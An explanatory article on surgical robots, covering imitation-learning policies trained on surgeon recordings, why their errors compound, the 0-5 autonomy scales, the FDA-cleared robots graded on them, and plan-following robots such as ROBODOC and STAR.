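# Surgical robots that learn from recorded surgeons, and how they are overseen

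## Surgical robots, their recordings, and how a policy is trained on them

A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient's body and moves them with motors. In most robotic operations today, a surgeon controls every movement of the instruments through a pair of hand controls. Several research groups now use a policy to do part of that work. A policy is a program trained to turn what the robot senses into its next movements, and these groups train theirs on recordings of surgeons. How much of the surgeon's work a policy can do depends on what the recordings contain and on how errors build up when a program copies a person.

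### A da Vinci operation and what it leaves behind

The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical. It is used for minimally invasive surgery, in which surgeons work through a few small cuts instead of one large one. Each cut holds a short tube called a trocar. A camera called an endoscope goes in through one trocar, and long, thin instruments through the others. A cart beside the patient carries three or four jointed arms that hold the camera and instruments. The surgeon sits at a console in the non-sterile part of the operating room, watches a 3D picture from the endoscope and moves the hand controls.

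This arrangement is teleoperation. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, class it as direct control, the lowest level of autonomy, because the robot follows the surgeon's commands and never moves by itself. Software works out which joints must turn to bring the instrument tip where the surgeon wants it, and can also scale down the movement. For *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017), a study of robot-assisted minimally invasive surgery (RAMIS), researchers set the instrument to travel a third as far as the hand, to mimic the da Vinci's fine setting. Neither their set-up nor the clinical da Vinci of the time returned forces to the hand, so surgeons had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device "is not actually a robot", since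 it cannot operate without direct human control.

Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 da Vinci procedures in 2025, 18% more than the year before, on an installed base of 11,106 systems, according to Intuitive's *Form 8-K* (2026). About two million were in the United States. By the end of 2025, more than 20 million patients had undergone da Vinci surgery since the robot's introduction (Intuitive, *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally*, 2026). But *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which 75.8% of minimally invasive abdominal operations were laparoscopic, meaning that surgeons worked with hand-held instruments through trocars, and only 24.2% were robotic. The robotic share is probably higher now, given that da Vinci general surgery in the United States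 grew by about 40% between 2023 and 2025.

A teleoperated robot has to measure its own joints to work, so it produces kinematics (the positions, angles and jaw openings of the instruments over time) as a by-product. Hand-held surgery leaves only the endoscope video, with no measurements of the instrument motion that a policy would have to copy.

Outside researchers can get very little training data from the millions of robotic operations performed. *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research* (D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) reports that access to a clinical da Vinci's kinematics required a research agreement with Intuitive. The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) offered a way around this. From 2012, Johns Hopkins University, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Intuitive took retired first-generation da Vinci systems, added open electronics, and supplied them to what became a network of 40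 research centres. A dVRK can log both views from the stereo endoscope, the kinematics of the surgeon's controls and of the instruments, forces and torques, and signals such as pedal presses. But these machines are used in laboratories, often on phantoms, which are artificial models of tissue. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that phantom recordings come with accurate actions but lack the visual variety of real tissue, while recordings of real tissue seldom come with actions.

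The kinematics are also recorded to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. The da Vinci's instruments are driven by cables that stretch, and their joints have play, so the angle the sensor reports differs from the instrument's actual angle. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, simulated the problem with a fixed random error of up to 0.05 radians at each joint. At a joint ten centimetres from the tip, an error of 0.05 radians moves the tip by five millimetres. A policy that relies only on the joint readings is subject to this error, which is one reason to give it the camera image as well.

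### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, where a demonstration is one recording of a person doing the task. Engineers cut each demonstration into moments. At moment t the recording holds an observation oₜ, which is what the cameras and sensors registered, and an action aₜ, which is what the person made the robot do. The policy, written π, takes in oₜ and puts out a predicted action âₜ. Training adjusts the numbers inside the policy until a quantity called the loss is small. Yan and colleagues use the simplest loss, the average squared gap between the predicted and the demonstrated action:

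loss = average over recorded moments of ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and training maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ), which raises the probability of the actions the person took. ("Behavioural cloning" is the field's name for this plain form of imitation learning.) Neither formula has a term for the patient, so the squared loss penalises a two-millimetre gap equally next to an artery and in empty space.

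For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, used a small data set to teach a cheap robot arm to do an assistant's job during stitching, which is to find the trailing thread, grasp it and pull it taut. An operator recorded 160 demonstrations by moving a "leader" arm by hand while the working arm mirrored it. The recordings contain 32,374 moments at ten per second, or a little under an hour. The observation at each moment consists of two camera images and six numbers, for five joint angles and the gripper. The action is six numbers giving the leader arm's position.

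Choosing what to include in the observation requires care. Yee and colleagues, who trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix, deliberately left out how far the instrument's jaws were open. When the observation included that number, the policy learned that a closed jaw should stay closed. This prediction is nearly always correct from one tenth of a second to the next, so it produces a low loss, but it is useless for deciding when to let go.

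### Action chunks, transformers and diffusion

From a single observation, most current policies predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future movements (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁). In the appendix policy, a chunk has 16 steps and covers 1.6 seconds of the surgeon's recorded motion. It specifies the displacement of the tip, the roll of the shaft and the jaw opening for each arm, and whether to switch on the cutting current for the cutting arm. The robot can carry out the whole chunk or only its beginning. On live rabbits, it carried out three steps and then predicted a new chunk from a new image. Between predictions the robot runs "open loop", meaning that no new image can change what it does, so a bleed that starts just after one prediction doesn't affect the movements until the next.

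Roboticists agree that chunks help but disagree about why. The usual explanations are that chunks capture the smoothness of human motion, or that they shorten the task by reducing the number of decisions. Lazzati and colleagues tested these explanations on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, which fits with people's delayed reactions. On some tasks, a policy that issued one action at a time, based on a deliberately old image, did at least as well as the chunked policy. On others, the chunked policy still did better. They attribute this remaining gap to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns many different delays at once and behaves somewhat like several policies averaged together.

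Two policy designs, both from 2023, recur in surgical work. One is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer weighs every part of its input, here image features and joint readings, against every other part, and outputs a whole chunk of actions in a single pass.

A diffusion policy builds the chunk gradually. During training, engineers add random noise to demonstrated chunks, and the network learns to remove it, given the camera image. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over several rounds (eight in the appendix policy) until a usable movement remains. The standard argument for diffusion is that it can handle disagreement between demonstrators. If half the surgeons pass a vessel on the left and half on the right, the squared loss favours the average path, which goes through the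 vessel, whereas a diffusion policy can settle on one side. It is less clear how much this ability helps in practice, because the diffusion policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained showed little sign of using it.

Some groups instead start from a vision-language-action model, a large network pretrained on images, text and robot data that accepts a written instruction. Wang and colleagues compared all three kinds of policy on the thread-grasping task. ACT succeeded in 50% of trials, the diffusion policy in 65%, and two vision-language-action models in 65% and 75%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the best and worst differ by only five successes and the ranking could easily change. All four policies failed mostly by reaching too far or not far enough in depth, and more demonstrations did not fix this.

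### Why copying fails over time

The loss measures a policy's predictions on images that a person's movements produced, but in a rollout, when the policy controls the robot, its own movements produce the next image. If the policy puts the grasper two millimetres too deep, the next image will look slightly different from anything in the recordings, because the surgeon never went there, and the next prediction is likely to be slightly worse. That prediction then moves the robot even further from the positions in the recordings.

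Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short. Let a task have T steps, let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and let the policy choose wrongly with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. At each of the T steps there is a chance of at most ε that the policy makes its first mistake. After that it may be lost, and every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong. Multiplying gives the bound, with J for total expected cost and π* for the demonstrator:

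J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy can take up to 10 extra bad steps in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Doubling the task's length raises the worst case to 40. Many tasks stay far below these limits, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the errors do grow this way.

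The worst case is harsher for instruments that move continuously. The square law counts each step as right or wrong, but a continuous movement is always slightly off. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) start from a proof that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and recovers from disturbances. They then show that action chunks can prevent this growth. A policy that reacts to every new image may feed its own errors back into its next movement and amplify them, and a long enough chunk interrupts that loop. This requires the robot to be stable when left alone, which is roughly true when a low-level controller steers the instrument towards commanded positions.

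A low loss on held-out recordings is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will behave once it is moving the instruments. Yee and colleagues compared 31 candidate designs in a simulator and found that designs which predicted the surgeon's recorded actions more accurately tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot.

### Corrections in the states the policy reaches

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, adds the situations a policy gets into that are missing from the original recordings. A first policy is trained on ordinary demonstrations and then run, and the states it visits are recorded, including the bad ones. An expert gives the right action for each state. These answers are added to the data, the policy is retrained on everything, and the process repeats. In early rounds, the expert can share control so that a poor first policy does not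 fill the data with irrelevant situations. The policy that did best in validation is kept at the end.

Under the assumptions of their proof, the extra cost now grows in proportion to T instead of T²:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policies themselves reached, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and DAgger helps a great deal, but u can be as large as T when a single wrong action spoils everything that follows, and the bound then grows with the square of T again.

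DAgger also takes a lot of an expert's time. Yan and colleagues replaced the surgeon with a second program. In simulation, they trained a "teacher" that had access to the true joint positions, and used it to correct a "student" that received only faulty joint readings and points tracked on the instrument. In simulated tests, the student followed a given path to within about 1.2 millimetres, compared with 0.6 for the teacher, and its error still grew slowly during a run. The method works for this task because following a given path is easy to define, but no comparable program exists to teach a student to dissect a gallbladder.

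Zhang and colleagues propose an easier method, which is to disturb the expert's movements slightly during the demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. They prove that this can make further rounds of correction unnecessary. The method suits phantoms and dead tissue better than patients.

### Seventeen steps in a row

Failures also compound over a whole procedure. SRT-H, a learned system from Johns Hopkins University, performs a gallbladder procedure with 17 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all 17 succeed with probability 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.95¹⁷, or 42%. For 99% of procedures to finish without a failure, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time.

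This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but the true success rate could be lower or higher. A poor grasp at step three makes step four harder, so success rates that engineers measure from clean starting positions will overestimate how often the whole procedure succeeds. On the other hand, failures may cluster in a few patients with difficult anatomy, in which case more than 84% of patients get through without a failed step. Retries change the result most. If the robot gets one independent second attempt at every step, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the whole procedure succeeds 96% of the time. But the robot can try again only if the first attempt did no harm, so a retry can fix a missed grasp but not a cut to the wrong duct.

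### Why tissue is harder than rigid objects

Automation in surgery began with bone because, as Yip and Das explain, bone is stiff. A plan drawn on a scan before the operation still fits the bone during surgery, so a robot can follow it much as a milling machine follows a drawing. Soft tissue changes shape when handled. Pulling on a gallbladder stretches and shifts whatever is attached to it, so the robot's own action moves its next target. Organs also differ between patients in shape, colour, fat and scarring, so even before the policy makes an error, a new patient presents it with a state that the demonstrations don't fully cover. Bleeding can, within seconds, hide the landmarks the policy relies on, and it requires actions, such as suction or pressure, that a recording of a smooth operation may not contain.

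The factor u in DAgger's guarantee is large for a cut, because the expert can't undo it even by taking over at once. Because a cut is irreversible, recordings of it are also scarce. When the surgeons working with Yee and colleagues recorded operations on live rabbits, they rehearsed the cut several times on each animal, pressing the pedal with the current off, and divided the appendix only in one final recording. They made 1,003 recordings on four animals this way. The policy could learn how to approach the appendix from hundreds of these recordings, but at most four showed what tissue looks like as it parts under the current.

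## The six levels of surgical autonomy and the 49 robots cleared in the United States

A policy that takes over part of an operation also takes over some of the surgeon's decisions. Surgeons and engineers use autonomy levels from 0 to 5 to grade how much of the deciding and acting a robot does. Researchers have put the same robot at different levels, mostly because they define the levels differently.

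### Levels 0 to 5

The scale comes from *Medical robotics*, a short editorial by twelve engineers, doctors and others (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017). They noted that the car industry had agreed on levels for self-driving and that medicine had nothing similar. Their proposed scale covered all medical robots, including artificial limbs and walking aids.

At level 0 (no autonomy), the robot follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation here, and also motion scaling, because the scaled-down movement is still the one the surgeon wanted. At level 1 (robot assistance), the surgeon keeps continuous control, but the robot gives some mechanical guidance. An example is a virtual fixture, a software boundary that resists the surgeon's hand when the instrument nears a forbidden area.

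At level 2 (task autonomy), the surgeon no longer controls the robot continuously, but starts a task that the robot carries out. In Yang and colleagues' example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary. At level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot also works out how to do the task, and the surgeon either chooses among several strategies or approves the one the robot has chosen. They thought that such a robot could work "without close oversight".

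A level 4 robot (high autonomy) makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one. A level 5 robot (full autonomy) needs no human. In 2017, Yang and colleagues considered a level 5 robot surgeon to be science fiction.

Later papers kept the names of the levels but changed the boundaries between them. In 2021, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, reserved level 3 for a robot that can adjust a plan during the operation and work out which task comes next. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, made two more important changes. They moved teleoperation up to level 1, keeping level 0 for operations without any robot, and they made the requirements for level 3 stricter. A robot that picks one strategy and waits for approval is at level 3 for Yang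 and colleagues, but at level 4 for Lee and colleagues if it could also finish the operation without the surgeon stepping in.

### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical devices, has a finer scheme. Its *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) gives manufacturers guidance on devices with a "degree of autonomy". Engineers first split the work into four functions: generating options for what to do next, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring what happens. They then decide whether a person or the machine performs each function.

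If each of the four functions belongs entirely to the surgeon or the machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, too many for six levels to distinguish. For example, a program that proposes where to cut but leaves the cutting to the surgeon generates options, while a robot that sews wherever the surgeon tells it to executes the surgeon's choice. Neither is clearly more autonomous, but assigning levels requires ranking them. The IEC's report avoids this problem by offering three methods of classification: a description in words, a yes-or-no method, and a weighted method that engineers apply to each function in turn.

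The working group behind the report tried to define a medical robot by its autonomy, but this didn't work because plenty of ordinary medical equipment also has some autonomy. One of the report's worked examples is the automated defibrillator, which few people would call a robot.

Lee and colleagues used the four functions to sharpen the six levels. Their definitions come out as follows.

| Level in Lee and colleagues | Generates options | Selects one | Executes | Monitors |
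|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

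"Robot" in the last column means that the machine checks its own actions. The surgeon may still supervise at any level.

### The count of cleared robots

Lee and colleagues then graded the surgical robots that the FDA had cleared for sale. They downloaded the agency's clearance decisions from January 2015 onwards, added records from a federal device registry, and updated the search in December 2023. One researcher screened the resulting 37,981 records, read 6,445 documents in full, and matched 1,620 of these to 49 distinct robots. They counted a machine as a surgical robot only if it had an instrument that enters the body or delivers energy through a cut or a natural opening, which excluded machines that treat tumours with radiation from outside.

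Of the 49 robots, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. None was higher. The level 2 robots were

- the Senhance, a console system for keyhole surgery;
- the CorPath GRX, which helps cardiologists steer instruments through blood vessels;
- the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water;
- the TMINI, a hand-held tool for knee surgery.

The three robots at level 3 are the TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

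These figures only weakly support the trend towards greater autonomy that Lee and colleagues see in them. The FDA first cleared two of the three level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015. Three of the 15 robots in the review that date from before 2015 (20%) are above level 1, compared with four of the 34 newer ones (12%). The older group is not a fair sample, because the review includes a robot from before 2015 only if its maker later obtained another clearance. Still, most of the growth has been in robots that a surgeon controls continuously.

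Forty-four of the robots came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five used the De Novo route, which is for devices with nothing comparable on the market. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data, including all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots had such data more often, but this may be chance because only seven robots were above level 1.

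Only two makers told the FDA that their robots used machine learning. Three others advertised it on their websites but did not mention it in their FDA summaries. In the two reported cases, it helped match the patient's position to a scan, control the camera and take measurements. Neither maker reported using it to cut or stitch.

The count ends in 2023, and more recent reviews describe the field similarly. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of how surgeons and robots share control, still uses the 2015–2023 clearances as its evidence that most cleared robots have little autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, from July 2026, reports that surgical robots usually have low autonomy and that surgeons keep authority over planning and emergencies.

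### One robot, several levels

Yang and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1 because they keep level 0 for operations without a robot. They define the levels differently, but nobody disputes what the machine does. A 2024 review, *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, goes further than Yang and colleagues and puts teleoperated robots in the same class as open surgery by hand. The difference in definitions also explains why Attanasio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that commercial surgical robots were "solidly resting at Level-0", while Lee and colleagues found 86% of them at level 1, even though both groups were largely describing the same machines.

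A new surgical robot can make headlines without being more autonomous than earlier ones. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots, with a head and two arms, had removed gallbladders from pigs. According to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), one humanoid led the first operation with a surgeon assisting, and two humanoids completed the second. Surgeons guided the robots in both operations. If they directed every movement, this was teleoperation, which is level 0 or 1 depending on the scale. The new feature was the humanoid body, which took up less space than ordinary surgical robots and could stand where a human assistant stands, so the surgeons involved hope to use these robots on ships and in villages.

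The FDA's claim about autonomy was narrower than Lee and colleagues report. They summarise the agency's position as being that all cleared systems have no autonomy, which seems to contradict the whole review. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, adopted a standard definition under which a robot must have "a degree of autonomy" and concluded that no robot on the market performed minimally invasive tasks autonomously. Intuitive sold the only cleared system of this class at the time, so the claim was in effect about the da Vinci. It did not cover bone-milling robots, and the paper states that it does not convey the agency's formal views.

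Lee and colleagues put the Senhance at level 2, but the FDA again stated, when it cleared the system in 2017, that such a device is not actually a robot. They grade each robot by its most autonomous function, and the Senhance can move its own camera, which is probably why they gave it the higher level. The FDA was describing the surgery, which the surgeon performs from a console. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees only "level 2" could easily think that the Senhance performs surgery by itself.

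The assigned levels vary most for active bone milling. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 because, by their account, its software designs a plan for each patient and the robot mills the bone after the surgeon approves the plan. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put active bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery (which uses focused radiation to destroy a target in the brain). They reason that the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue.

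That test depends only on who executes the procedure. In the scheme of Lee and colleagues, the robot already takes over execution at level 2, so execution alone can't be enough for level 4. Applied consistently, the test would also move the AquaBeam from level 2 to level 4, since its water jet removes tissue by itself once the treatment map is complete, and would leave little for levels 2 and 3 to describe. Yang and colleagues also required a level 4 robot to make medical decisions, which a robot following an approved cutting path doesn't do. Level 3 fits better, but only if the software generated the plan. If the surgeon chose the size and position of the implant, the robot would be at level 2 by the same definitions.

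Attanasio and colleagues call a machine "automatic" if its behaviour is predictable and it can make only small adjustments, so that it fails when conditions change a lot. They call it "autonomous" if it can cope with large changes by replanning its task. By this test, a robot that mills along a fixed path is automatic, no matter how little the surgeon does meanwhile.

Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) claimed in *A human in the loop in surgery automation* that "most surgical robots are at level 3", but they gave no count, and no definition of level 3 supports the claim. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) wrote in *On Healthcare Robots* that in most robotic surgery the surgeon either controls the robot remotely or shares control with it, which doesn't fit level 3 on any of these scales. Counting operations instead of models would make the claim even less plausible, because surgeons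 perform so many operations with the da Vinci. The most likely explanation is that they mistook the highest level on the market for the typical one. Yang and colleagues had written only that "some devices and procedures" had reached level 3.

Learned policies are hard to place for a different reason. Lee and colleagues limit level 2 to predictable, "preprogrammed" actions, but nobody programs the individual movements of a policy trained on recordings. Such a policy isn't automatic in Attanasio and colleagues' sense, because it isn't fully predictable. It isn't clearly autonomous either, because they expect an autonomous robot to plan with explicit knowledge, such as logical rules. Yang and colleagues' looser wording puts a policy that performs one task after the surgeon starts it at level 2, along with a water jet that follows a map the surgeon has approved. An engineer can check the map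 before the operation, but can find out what a policy will do only by running it many times under varied conditions.

### Levels, risk and oversight

The risk of using a surgical robot depends partly on the operation, so a higher level of autonomy does not always mean a higher risk. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to grow as robots took over more of the sensing, deciding and acting. But the ARTAS iX, at level 3, takes hair follicles from the scalp, while the da Vinci, at level 0 or 1, is cleared for use in coronary bypass surgery, where a slip can kill the patient. A heart pacemaker senses, decides and acts for years with no doctor involved, and Gumbs and colleagues call it level 5 "in all but name", yet it is routine because it makes one narrow kind of decision. Lee and colleagues write that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific", and the IEC's report lists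 a lower overall risk among the possible reasons for giving a device more autonomy.

Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, address this by adding two more scales, each from 1 to 5. One grades the surroundings, from a training phantom through rigid tissue such as bone to a living body that moves and bleeds. The other grades the task, with moving pegs on a training board at 1, suturing at 4 and stopping an acute bleed at 5. A robot that sews silicone and a robot that sews the bowel of a living animal may both be at autonomy level 2, but the added grades show how much harder the second job is. Because the grades measure difficulty rather than harm, a simple cut in the wrong place would get a low grade for its task.

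Researchers disagree about whether human oversight decreases at the higher levels of the scale. Yang and colleagues wrote of "decreasing human oversight" at these levels. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues replied that the surgeon performs less of the surgery, while oversight, in the sense of supervising someone else's work, increases. Staff must still position the patient, set up the robot and choose its settings. A later survey, *A Review on the Form and Complexity of Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), found scholars still divided between those who expect less human participation and those who expect more complicated interaction.

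Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word. Yang and colleagues meant how closely a person controls the machine, while the Leiden group meant how much of the person's job consists of watching it. The Leiden group is right under its own definition, at least up to level 4. But spending more time supervising doesn't make the supervision effective. A surgeon who watches a robot for an hour supervises more than one who operates by hand, but may still be slower to notice that something is wrong. The IEC's report treats this as a design problem and gives separate guidance on the operator's situational awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction, none of which an autonomy level describes.

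The levels do help to divide responsibility. At the bottom of the scale, the division is simple. Attanasio and colleagues report that, because the da Vinci makes no decisions, Intuitive has been able to claim that the surgeon bears all the responsibility unless the equipment fails. They say this is why only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016 reached trial, although lawsuits end before trial for many reasons. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews and approves what the robot will do, and so is responsible for the decision to go ahead. It is less clear who is responsible if the robot carries out a good plan badly. Yang and colleagues argued that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while medical bodies license it, as they license human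 surgeons.

Responsibility is hardest to assign at the middle levels of autonomy, where surgeon, hospital staff and robot share the work. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed standard "Robo-Terms" to establish in advance who is responsible for what. They are modeled on Incoterms, the standard trade terms that define when the risk for a shipment passes from seller to buyer.

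Such terms would have to apply to individual steps of an operation, because one robot can do some steps by itself and leave others to the surgeon. In the interviews for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot was performing each part of the procedure, and all of them expected the surgeon to be in the room. *The robotic PIANO* calls for a declaration for each automated function, stating the conditions the function needs, how it can fail, how it hands control back, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it.

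## Robots that carry out a plan the surgeon has approved

A surgeon can check what a robot will do before it starts if its movements follow from a plan that a person can read. Robots that mill bone have worked this way in patients since 1992, and a research robot has stitched the bowels of live pigs from a plan. Neither kind copies recordings of surgeons.

### Milling bone

Surgeons in Sacramento, California, first used ROBODOC on a patient in November 1992. The orthopaedic surgeon William Bargar and the veterinarian Howard Paul had developed it with engineers from IBM for hip replacements without cement. The implant's stem sits in the hollow of the thigh bone, and the bone has to grow onto it. Surgeons working by hand hammer in a rasp to make room for the stem, which leaves gaps and occasionally cracks the bone. ROBODOC made the cavity with a spinning cutter instead. Its descendant, the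 TSolution One, prepares bone for both hip and knee implants.

The surgeon makes most of the decisions before the operation. A CT scan gives a three-dimensional image of the bone. At a workstation, the surgeon picks an implant from a digital library, tries different sizes and positions on the image, and approves a combination. Software then works out the cutter's path from the shape of the implant, so the surgeon has settled the shape of the cavity before cutting begins. That makes the TSolution One a level 2 robot, not level 3, under Lee and colleagues' definitions.

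In the operating room, the robot still has to find the bone. The plan uses the coordinates of the scan, and the robot has coordinates of its own. Matching the two is called registration. At first, surgeons put metal pins into the thigh bone before the scan, and the robot later located the same pins. The pins meant an extra procedure and left some patients with knee pain. In later versions, the surgeon touches a set of points on the bone's surface with a probe, and software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring those points closest to the scanned surface:

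minimise Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a touched point and qᵢ is the nearest point on the scanned surface. Since bone is rigid, R and t contain only six unknowns (three angles and three distances), which fix the position of every point in the plan. But a good fit at the touched points doesn't guarantee a good fit everywhere. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a cut ten centimetres from the centre of rotation will be off by 1.7 millimetres. A careful surgeon therefore touches a few more landmarks and checks that they appear in the right place on the screen before letting the robot cut.

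A clamp then holds the bone to the robot, and the cutter follows its path without anyone steering it. The surgeon watches, rinses the cut and holds a control with a stop button. The robot also stops automatically if a sensor detects that the bone has shifted in the clamp, or if the force on the cutter rises too high. If the bone has shifted, the surgeon has to register it again or finish with hand tools.

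Surgeons often had to finish by hand. *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement* (Honl and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial in Germany, where hospitals took up ROBODOC in the 1990s. The trial randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual hip replacement. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon switched to the manual method. A later Korean study, *Causes and Patterns of Aborting a Robot-Assisted Arthroplasty* (Chun and colleagues, 2011), found that surgeons abandoned the robot in roughly a fifth of 100 operations. This does not necessarily leave the patient worse off, because the half-milled cavity does not close up or bleed dangerously while the surgeon reaches for a rasp.

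The complications in the German trial are more worrying. Among the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 11 (18%) later had a dislocated hip, compared with three of the 80 manual patients (4%). Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocations or a severe limp, and in all eight the surgeons found a torn gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Yet the robot had performed its own task well, with straighter stems than in the manual group and legs closer to equal in length.

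This was probably because the cutter and clamp needed more room than hand tools, so surgeons had to pull or detach more muscle. The plan described the bone and the implant in fine detail but left out the muscle. A patient could therefore end up with a limp even if the surgeon had checked the whole plan before approving it and the robot had followed it to within a fraction of a millimetre.

These figures come from an early version of the machine and one type of hip operation, so they shouldn't be read as the TSolution One's complication rate. Stulberg and Zadzilka's *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA* (2021) reports a US trial of that robot on 115 knee patients. About 11% of the legs were more than three degrees out of alignment afterwards, compared with 32% in published results for manual surgery. The manual patients were treated by other surgeons in other hospitals, so some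 of the difference may not be due to the robot.

### Stitching bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) carries out a plan on tissue that moves. It sews two cut ends of bowel into one tube, a procedure called anastomosis. The stitches have to be close and even, because a gap lets bowel contents leak into the abdomen, which can be fatal.

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan et al., 2016) describes the first experiments on live animals. The team operated through an open cut and brought the bowel out to where the cameras could see it. A surgeon first placed small dots of fluorescent glue along the edges of the tissue. The dots glow in near-infrared light, so a camera can see them even through blood, and a second camera measures depth. They serve as reference points for STAR, roughly like the metal pins used with the first ROBODOC, except that the software has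 to keep locating them because the tissue moves. The planner uses their positions to space the stitches evenly and add extra ones at the corners. The robot then drives the needle through the tissue and tightens the thread, and the operator can correct its position before a stitch.

About 60% of the stitches needed no correction, and the operator made small adjustments to the rest. The team also used bowel taken from dead pigs to compare STAR with surgeons who sewed by hand, laparoscopically or using a da Vinci. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced, and its joins withstood more pressure before leaking. But in the live pigs, STAR took at least 35 minutes to make a join that a surgeon made by hand in about eight. All four pigs it operated on survived the follow-up week without complications.

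By 2022, the team had moved the procedure inside the abdomen, passing the camera and instruments through small cuts. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues reported the results in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *At the cutting edge*. One arm holds the suturing tool and the other a pair of cameras. A neural network uses the video and the glowing markers to find where the stitches should go and to track how far the tissue has moved. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helps it pull the thread to the right tension. STAR therefore uses machine learning to locate tissue, but a conventional planner and controller produce its movements.

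In suturing, the surgeon has more to approve than in bone milling, and must do so more often. The software proposes several stitch plans, and the surgeon chooses one, changes it if necessary and starts it. If the tissue then moves too far from where it was when the software made the plan, the system alerts the operator, who decides whether to ask for a new plan. The operator also watches each stitch and repositions the tool if the needle is about to miss the tissue edge.

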